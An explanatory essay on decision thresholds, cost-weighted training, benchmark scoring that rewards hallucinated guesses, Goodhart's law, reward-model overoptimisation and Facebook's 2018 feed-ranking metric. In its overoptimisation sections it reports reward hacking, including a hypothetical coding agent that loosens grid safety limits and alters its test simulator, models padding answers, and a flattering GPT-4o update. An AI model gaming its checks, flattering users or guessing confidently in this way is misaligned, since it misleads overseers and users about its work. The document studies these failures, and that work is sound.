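A patient with a 5% risk gets treatment under her own decision rule but not under the insurer's. The two may agree that her risk is 5% and differ only on the threshold for treatment, because their interests conflict. Adding up everyone's costs, as many economists would, gives a threshold of 4%, so she gets treatment. But this requires putting a dollar value on a danger to health, and a poorer patient might name a lower figure only because she has less money.

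An auditor can also use the formula in reverse. A threshold of t implies that a false positive costs t/(1 − t) times as much as a false negative. If the city contacts the 50 households with the highest risk of eviction each month, and the 50th has a 20% risk, the city is acting as if an unnecessary call cost a quarter as much as a missed family. If the 50th household has a 10% risk the next month, the implied ratio falls to a ninth, even though nobody on the council has changed their mind. The ratio changes because the budget fixes the number of calls, so the threshold depends on how risk is distributed that month.

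### What an average leaves out

Even when people agree on how much each kind of error should count, an average loss does not show which people the errors affect. Suppose a model makes decisions about 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the developers can choose between three versions.

| Version | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Total errors | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
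| 1 | 10% (90 people) | 30% (30 people) | 120 | 20% |
| 2 | 12% (108 people) | 12% (12 people) | 120 | 12% |
| 3 | 8% (72 people) | 45% (45 people) | 117 | 26.5% |

A loss that counts every person equally is the same for versions 1 and 2 and lower for version 3, which is wrong about nearly half of group B. Lowering a group's error rate by one percentage point removes nine errors in group A but only one in group B, so training can reduce the loss much more by improving accuracy for the larger group.

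The developers could instead average the two groups' error rates, which favours version 2. But this gives each person in group B as much weight as nine people in group A, and version 2 makes 18 more errors in group A than version 1 does. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on one's values, and reporting the two rates separately at least lets other people see the trade-off.

The total number of errors also doesn't show how many were of each kind. If a false alarm counts as 1 point and a missed case as 99, then 120 false alarms add up to 120 points and 120 missed cases add up to 11,880.

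### Training with the costs or adding them afterwards

A developer who has settled on a ratio of 99 to 1 can put it into the loss function, so that during training an error on an X-ray showing pneumonia counts 99 times as much as an error on any other X-ray. Or the developer can train without weights and adjust the predictions later. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Misaligned by Design* and found that the second usually worked better, even when they judged both by the weighted loss. The first is nonetheless common, and it sounds safer because the model trains on what its owner cares about.

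The four economists trained neural networks on two standard image tasks. One network was trained to detect diseases in chest X-rays. The other, a newer type called a transformer, was trained to sort everyday pictures from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections. In most tests they chose one class, such as pneumonia or cats, and gave it 99 times the weight of any other. They scaled the weights so that a model that predicted using only class frequencies would have the same loss with or without them. They ran each version five times and scored it on images not used in training.

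For the unweighted models, they adjusted the predictions with a formula. With two classes, it turns an estimated probability q into

99q / (99q + (1 − q))

A probability of 1% becomes 50%, so picking the likelier class after the adjustment is the same as acting above 1%.

The table gives averages over the five runs. A lower weighted loss is better. The last column shows the adjusted models' gain in classification utility, a score that counts correct final decisions and weights the emphasised class more heavily.

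| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (a lung abnormality) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| All X-ray classes, weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
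| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

In every row except infiltration, the worst run with later adjustment had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training. Final decisions improved less, and in two rows not at all, because many changes in a probability don't move it across a threshold. Without the later adjustment, the unweighted models did significantly worse on the weighted loss than the models trained with weights.

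Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two things a loss function rewards, which are learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to predict based on what the model has learned. Weights reward the right choice because they push the model to predict pneumonia even when the risk is low. But once most predictions are close to 100%, looking more carefully at the X-ray changes them very little, so the model gains less from learning.

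If half of a group of patients have a 20% risk and the other half a 60% risk, a model that learns to tell the two halves apart lowers its unweighted log loss by 13%. With weights of 99 to 1, the best predictions for the two halves are 96% and 99%, and learning the difference lowers the loss by only 7%.

However, the effect reverses at very low risks. If the two halves had risks of 0.5% and 1.5%, learning to tell them apart would lower the unweighted loss by 2.4% and the weighted loss by 5.0%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights can strengthen the reward for learning at extreme probabilities. Only about 0.3% of their training X-rays showed pneumonia, so many patients probably had risks this low. The paper's explanation may therefore be incomplete for its opening example.

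There could also be a statistical reason. Heavy weights make the model depend on a small number of X-rays, so chance features of those images matter more. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation and reply that, if it were right, unweighted training would do better even without the adjustment. But a model trained without the weights will do badly on a weighted loss until someone adjusts its predictions, however much it has learned, so their reply doesn't settle the question and the measured result remains better supported than the explanation for it.

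### Keeping the costs in a visible rule

If the costs of errors can be set after training, a developer can keep them in a separate decision rule. The insurer and the patient in the earlier example could then use the same model with thresholds of 10% and 1%, and a regulator who preferred 4% could require it without the model being retrained. A hospital could also publish its threshold, so patients who disagreed would know what to object to. Cost weights in the training code are harder to find, and they distort the probabilities that other users might need. According to Autor and colleagues, research on fairness between groups similarly finds that it usually works better to train a model without fairness constraints and adjust the decisions afterwards.

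Besides their own experiments, they cite earlier research that supports keeping costs separate from training. In problems with two classes, using the costs in the decision mattered more than whether they were also used in training. In such settings, a developer who kept the costs separate might gain no accuracy but would lose little.

The result may not hold beyond image classification with several classes, which is what Autor and colleagues studied. They did not study fairness, sequences of decisions or data that change after training. They think weighted training might do better where the early stages of learning are very easy. A well-chosen threshold also cannot correct for a badly chosen target, such as predicting medical costs instead of illness.

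### Scores that reward guessing

A chatbot usually answers in words, without giving a probability to which its owner could apply a threshold. The scores that developers use to compare models affect whether it gives an answer or says it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of these scores encourage guessing. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

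"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucinations partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A fact that appears only once in the training data, such as an obscure person's birthday, follows no pattern the model could learn. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering scores better even when p is 0.01. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

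*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidelines, which rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Three of the paper's four researchers worked at OpenAI, which publishes its models' results on several of the benchmarks that reward guessing. Rewarding guesses is partly a proxy error, since it conflicts with the company's stated preference. But if a company mainly wants to top a leaderboard, a model that guesses serves that aim.

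The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). This is Elkan's threshold again, with L as the cost of a wrong answer and 1 as the cost of withholding a right one. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test designer sets

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

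Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. To show how much the penalty can matter, the last two columns below apply penalties to those results, in points per 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
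| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its lead came from guessing, and it disappeared when the researchers told both models to guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

### Telling the model the penalty

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some national exams in India. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should include the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers only when confident and one that guesses more freely will each score higher under some penalties, and neither can adjust its answers to the penalty.

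They tested the idea on four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. As a simple safeguard, each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores. Without the safeguard, all four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough to prevent them from scoring worse at penalties of 3 and 9 than if they had never answered.

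Smaller models seem to respond mostly to the prompt's wording. Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, raising the threshold slightly reduced abstentions. If a benchmark counted only how often a model abstained, its users could therefore mistake a reaction to the phrasing for good judgement about risk.

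Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. He asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, used graded answers to convert the response into a probability, and kept only answers above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75. When the conversion used one set of trivia questions and the test used another, the scores at 0.75 were worse than for never answering. Applying the threshold separately depends on good probabilities, as it does in medicine.

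Training on penalties can also work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. According to Moon, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that models trained for one specific penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. This is evidence that the result of Autor and colleagues does not extend to language models, at least when the owner knows the penalty in advance and has the resources to train a separate model for each one.

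OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that no model will ever be right every time because some questions have no available answer. The problem will therefore remain even as models learn more and search the web. Kalai and colleagues concede that their proposal has a different weakness, since people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. The developer still has to choose one for them. Users also get little warning that an answer is a guess. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge.

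### Whether benchmarks have changed

In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark of 6,000 questions that penalises wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper describing it, cites Kalai and colleagues as a reason for the penalty. The benchmark's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores abstentions, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that, at launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

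With a penalty of 1, a model that often guesses can still score well if it gets enough questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals, although The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its hallucination rate at 88%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, so Gemini rarely declined to answer when it lacked the correct answer.

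By early 2026 Artificial Analysis had included the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though they wanted penalties in the established tests themselves. The benchmark is only one component of the index and does not decide the ranking. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 topped the index that spring despite being more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently.

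Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that, in version 5.0 of the index, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the total and the non-hallucination rate for 5%. These weights also affect how sure a model should be before it answers. If the index simply adds the two percentages in that proportion, a model that gets half the questions right and declines a quarter should answer one more only if it is at least 67% sure. For a model that gets a fifth right and declines two fifths, the threshold is about 48%. Probably no one meant to set a different standard for each model.

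The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis now lists is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3 Pro's rate a year earlier was 88%, but the figures do not show how much of the drop is due to the new scoring.

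## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect proxy

A benchmark that penalises wrong answers is a better proxy for honesty than one that rewards guessing, but it is still a proxy. AI companies will train and choose their models to do well on it, and whether this helps depends partly on how hard they optimise for it. A proxy can match its owner's aim closely in ordinary cases and fail once a system searches for the case with the highest score.

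Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Suppose that, among the answers people have compared, the longer ones are always better. A reward model, which learns to predict human approval, will then give long answers high scores. A chatbot that maximises those scores will write answers far longer than any the raters saw, even though the correlation between length and quality holds only within the range they saw. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

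### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The popular version of his law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

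- Regressional: choosing the highest score also means choosing the luckiest error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
- Extremal: strong selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its highest readings understate the likely damage.
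- Causal: someone raises the proxy in a way that does nothing for the aim. A teacher who changes pupils' grades does not teach them anything.
- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. According to a well-known story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

More accurate measurement helps the basketball team, because the team selects less for luck when the errors are smaller. It would not have helped the colonial authorities, whose count of dead cobras may already have been perfect.

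### When harder selection still pays

Regressional error alone can be fairly harmless. Suppose a company generates several answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer has a true value V, and the score is M = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of an answer with score m is then

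E[V | M = m] = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = m/2

| Answers to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value if the company could see V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of the winner's score is luck, so a company that takes scores at face value will be more disappointed the more answers it compares. But the winner's true value still rises, even though scores and true values hardly correlate among the very highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. Halving every score would correct the company's expectations but would not change which answer wins.

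The outcome is different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average value of the selected answers falls back to that of an unselected answer as the required score rises. The last column below shows this for an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1.

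| Minimum score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |

With a minimum score of 100, the figure for heavy-tailed errors is 0.03. A true value of 10 practically never occurs, but one answer in a thousand has an error above 10. A score that high therefore almost always comes from an ordinary answer with a huge error.

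Selecting for a high proxy score can be worse than not selecting at all if large errors tend to accompany low true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which the average true value falls towards its minimum as the required score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but a negative correlation between score and true value among the top scores when the error has a power-law tail thicker than the true value's.

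So an owner would like to know whether a proxy's errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues had two open reward models score random strings and chatbot text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are too. The reassuring results also require errors to be independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true of real reward models.

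### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without random error, because it omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with limited resources, in which a person cares about several goods but gives an AI system an objective that covers only some of them.

Suppose there are two goods, a and b, and the person's utility is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before. The total of a and b can be at most 10. The world starts at a = 1 and b = 4, and the AI's objective is ln a.

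| a | b | Proxy (ln a) | True utility (ln a + ln b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.79 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

At first the AI uses spare resources, and utility more than doubles. Once a and b total 10, the AI can raise a only by reducing b. The last step adds 0.10 to the proxy but lowers the person's utility by 2.21. The highest possible utility is 3.22, with 5 units of each good, so stopping at the second row would have given the person nearly all of the benefit.

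Their main theorem generalises this. Under its assumptions, fully optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to a given level u or lower, however low u is, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that utility rises continuously with every good, that the proxy does the same for the goods it includes, and that more of any good uses up resources. It also assumes that, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This compactness condition is also necessary for the guarantee. It holds if, for example, utility and resource use are sums of separate terms for each good, extra units always use at least a minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero.

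The proviso about how far an omitted good can fall matters in practice. If a law kept b at 1 or more in the example, even full optimisation would leave the person better off than at the start. The AI leaves them worse off only if it can push b below about 0.42.

It also matters who benefits from b. An owner who cares about both goods and can see what is happening would stop the AI near the second row. But if b benefits tenants or neighbours and the owner cares only about a, the owner would prefer each row of the table to the one above it.

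Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's 2026 objection that real designers try to include everything, if only crudely. They look for proxies that fail even though they take account of every good. They also study proxies that are exactly right about most states of the world. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, so a proxy could be right about 99.9% of them and still lead a strong optimiser to the crash. This shows that such proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

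### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models from the GPT-3 generation. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

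They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original chatbot's by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

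Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the original chatbot, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. In the best-of-n curve, α sets how fast the gain rises at first and β sets how soon it turns down. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers to choose from and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

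Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline after the peak mainly to extremal failure, because regressional error of the kind in the table of 10 and 1,000 answers would slow the rise but not reverse it.

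The gold model was itself a proxy for people, so the experiment does not measure any gap between the model's scores and what people want. Companies have encountered such a gap in practice, as OpenAI did with a 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

The pattern persists with newer methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports it for reinforcement learning, for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and for selection among finished answers.

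 According to the survey, the direct methods also stray from what people intended once training moves a model far enough from its starting point.

More human feedback lets an owner optimise further, but only slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the owner allows. Once K exceeds log M, the data cannot support further gains, and more optimisation risks making the answers worse. The logarithm makes progress expensive. If data are the limit, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although a 70-billion-parameter model again stood in for people.

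In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained against a proxy for quality began to write longer answers with more citations and jargon, and avoided committing to a conclusion. On 84 held-out examples, its proxy score rose but its correctness did not. The paper proves that never committing is the best strategy when a proxy rewards surface features and does not penalise abstention. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" cause the opposite problem by encouraging models to guess.

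### The argument that strong optimisation ends in catastrophe

In these experiments, excessive optimisation produced poor answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that with a sufficiently capable system the result would tend to be catastrophic. The paper considers objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. In one example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages on the power grid and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. This reduces the number of outages but increases the risk of a huge blackout.

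Marklund and colleagues use incompetence as a baseline for defining catastrophe. A robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A highly capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal, which an incompetent robot could not do. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen threshold between these two outcomes.

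They then ask how much information about human preferences an objective must contain to stay above the threshold. Their lower bound, in bits, is

(1/p) × D(V†, V₀)

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and V† is the safety threshold. V₀ is roughly how well things go when an agent optimises an unrelated goal (the mean result plus half its standard deviation). D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V† and V₀. The factor 1/p appears because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

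If V† = 0.5, V₀ = 0.001 and p is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion choices. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the coding agent could require millions or billions of terabytes. The conclusion depends heavily on these quantities, which nobody has measured.

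The proof also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then finds the best possible strategy for that objective. It also assumes that what people want is independent of what the agent can achieve, and that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about whether the next one would be.

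The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into groups whose members are equally good, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if people's preferences divide outcomes into a few broad groups, such as "the lights stay on", a capable agent could nearly always reach at least one outcome in some group, and the factor 1/p would shrink to about 1. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far human values generalise in this way. They also leave open whether the argument applies to models that companies stop training before release, since these may not be optimising any fixed objective.

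### Why many proxies survive strong optimisation

Engineers routinely optimise proxies hard and often get what they want. A supermarket can train a model to forecast demand for bread, minimising its error as far as the data allow, without causing a disaster. One reason is that the model can only output a number. It cannot take resources from anything the objective omits, so the table with goods a and b does not describe its situation. A system that can spend money, change software or influence people has more ways to take those resources.

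A proxy is also safer if it checks the aim directly. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes tuning the software around a language model agent against a simulated environment that verifies exactly whether the agent has completed its task. The agent cannot score better there by impressing a fallible judge. This protection is lost if the agent can alter the checker, as the coding agent did with its simulator.

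Some aims are easy to satisfy. Suppose people considered 600 of the 1,024 railway settings perfect. By a theorem of Cross and colleagues, a proxy could then guarantee the worst outcome only if it scored at least 601 settings (59%) wrongly, because it would have to score every perfect setting too low and the crash too high. Fewer errors could still cause a less severe failure.

Braganza offers a more general defence. He represents a proxy and a social goal as two directions, much as in Baker's model of incentives. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, people who care only about the proxy still do some good, and he presumes that most proxies are like this. But his model keeps the angle fixed however far people pursue the proxy. In the example with two goods, pursuing a helps while there are spare resources but does harm once b becomes scarce, so a proxy that has worked well under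 mild optimisation may still fail when optimised harder.

### Limiting optimisation and what it costs

The simplest precaution is to stop early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, optimising even an objective that contains very little information can be better than not optimising, provided the agent does so weakly enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. The law does not specify when to stop, and the owner cannot judge this from the proxy score, which usually keeps rising after the true value has peaked.

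A related design, the quantiliser, chooses at random from the top-scoring share of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If one option in a million is a disaster with a very high score, a quantiliser choosing from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it, whereas a thorough search for the maximum would find it nearly every time. The quantiliser performs worse, however, when the proxy is sound. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, a random answer from the top 1% has an average value of 1.88, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000.

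Developers of chatbots more often keep the model close to a trusted baseline by subtracting a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early and did not improve the best score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that the result might change with other settings. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If some answer has an enormous score t, a chatbot that gives it a fraction c/t of the time raises its average score by about c. The larger t is, the less often the chatbot needs to give that answer, so the penalty shrinks towards zero while the other answers get no better. Capping the reward prevents this, but then the proxy can't distinguish between answers above the cap.

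Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a different kind of restraint, in which the AI must leave every good omitted from its objective as it found it. In the example with goods a and b, such an AI would stop at a = 6 and b = 4, with a utility of 3.18, where the maximum is 3.22. Outside a simple model, the AI would need to know which goods to leave unchanged, and a designer who could list them all could have included them in the objective.

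Averaging several measures reduces the luck in the score. If the company averaged four scores with independent errors, the top-scoring of 1,000 answers would have a true value of 2.90 instead of 2.29. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a way to train a system against a set of plausible proxies, so that exploiting the flaws of one is not enough to score well. Extra measures cost money and, like combined labels, help little if they share a flaw.

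An owner can also keep one measure out of training and use it only for checking. For chatbots, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements, hostile prompts and safety tests, because a high reward-model score is not enough. Human judgements are slow and expensive, which is why developers use reward models. If a team keeps choosing whichever version does best on the held-back measure, it becomes a target too.

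Finally, the owner can update the objective as the system changes the world. At a = 6 and b = 4, an extra unit of b is worth more than an extra unit of a, so the person could switch the objective to b until the two are equal, which is the best possible state. For chatbots, Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model in k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed the same. Going from four rounds to sixteen would therefore add only as much as going from one to four. Retraining would not reduce regressional error.

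Updating the objective works only if people notice the harm and respond faster than the system causes it, and if the system does not stop them from making the change. It also depends on the owner's motives, because an owner who cares only about *a* has no reason to correct the objective when *b* falls to 0.1.

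## Choosing what a social media feed should maximise

In January 2018 Facebook's managers thought the objective used to rank posts in the company's main feed was failing, so they replaced it with one they called "meaningful social interactions". Documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to Congress in 2021 show what staff expected from the change and what they saw afterwards. Much of the story concerns a few weights in the ranking formula. Other large platforms rank posts in a similar way.

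### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, the platform has far more posts available than the person will read. For each candidate post, machine learning models estimate the probability that this person will take each of several actions, such as liking the post or commenting on it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

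score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of user action, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

In this invented example, a platform predicts three user actions for each of three posts. The first set of weights gives a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a long comment 30, close to the values Facebook chose in 2018. The second set counts every action equally.

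| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Long comment | Score with weights 1, 5, 30 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 5% | 1% | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Article attacking a political party | 5% | 6% | 4% | 1.55 | 0.15 |
| Guide to fixing a tap | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.45 | 0.225 |

With the first weights, the political article scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 + 30 × 0.04 = 1.55 and ranks highest, but with equal weights it ranks last. If a like stays at 1 point and a reaction at 5, the article ranks above the holiday photo whenever a comment is worth more than about 6.7 points.

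Both orders come from the same predictions, so more accurate models would not show which is better. The weights express how much the platform wants each action, and someone at the company has to choose them.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had two reasons for the 2018 change, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. Publicly, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends and family, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Internally, managers also worried that users were commenting, liking and resharing less. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) reports that staff devised the new metric quickly, in December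 2017, in response to these declines.

The metric, known as MSI, gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook ranked posts in the feed to produce as many points as possible.

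By Facebook's measures, the change mostly worked. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when the company's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

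One reason is that an angry comment could earn as many points as a friendly one. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in autumn 2018. One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts listed things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. Political parties noticed the same pattern. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that it had raised the share of negative posts from half to 80% because of the new algorithm, an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

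Facebook's researchers found in the company's own data that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Publishers and political parties that depend on Facebook for an audience have reached a similar conclusion, though they have a motive to blame its algorithm for their own choices.

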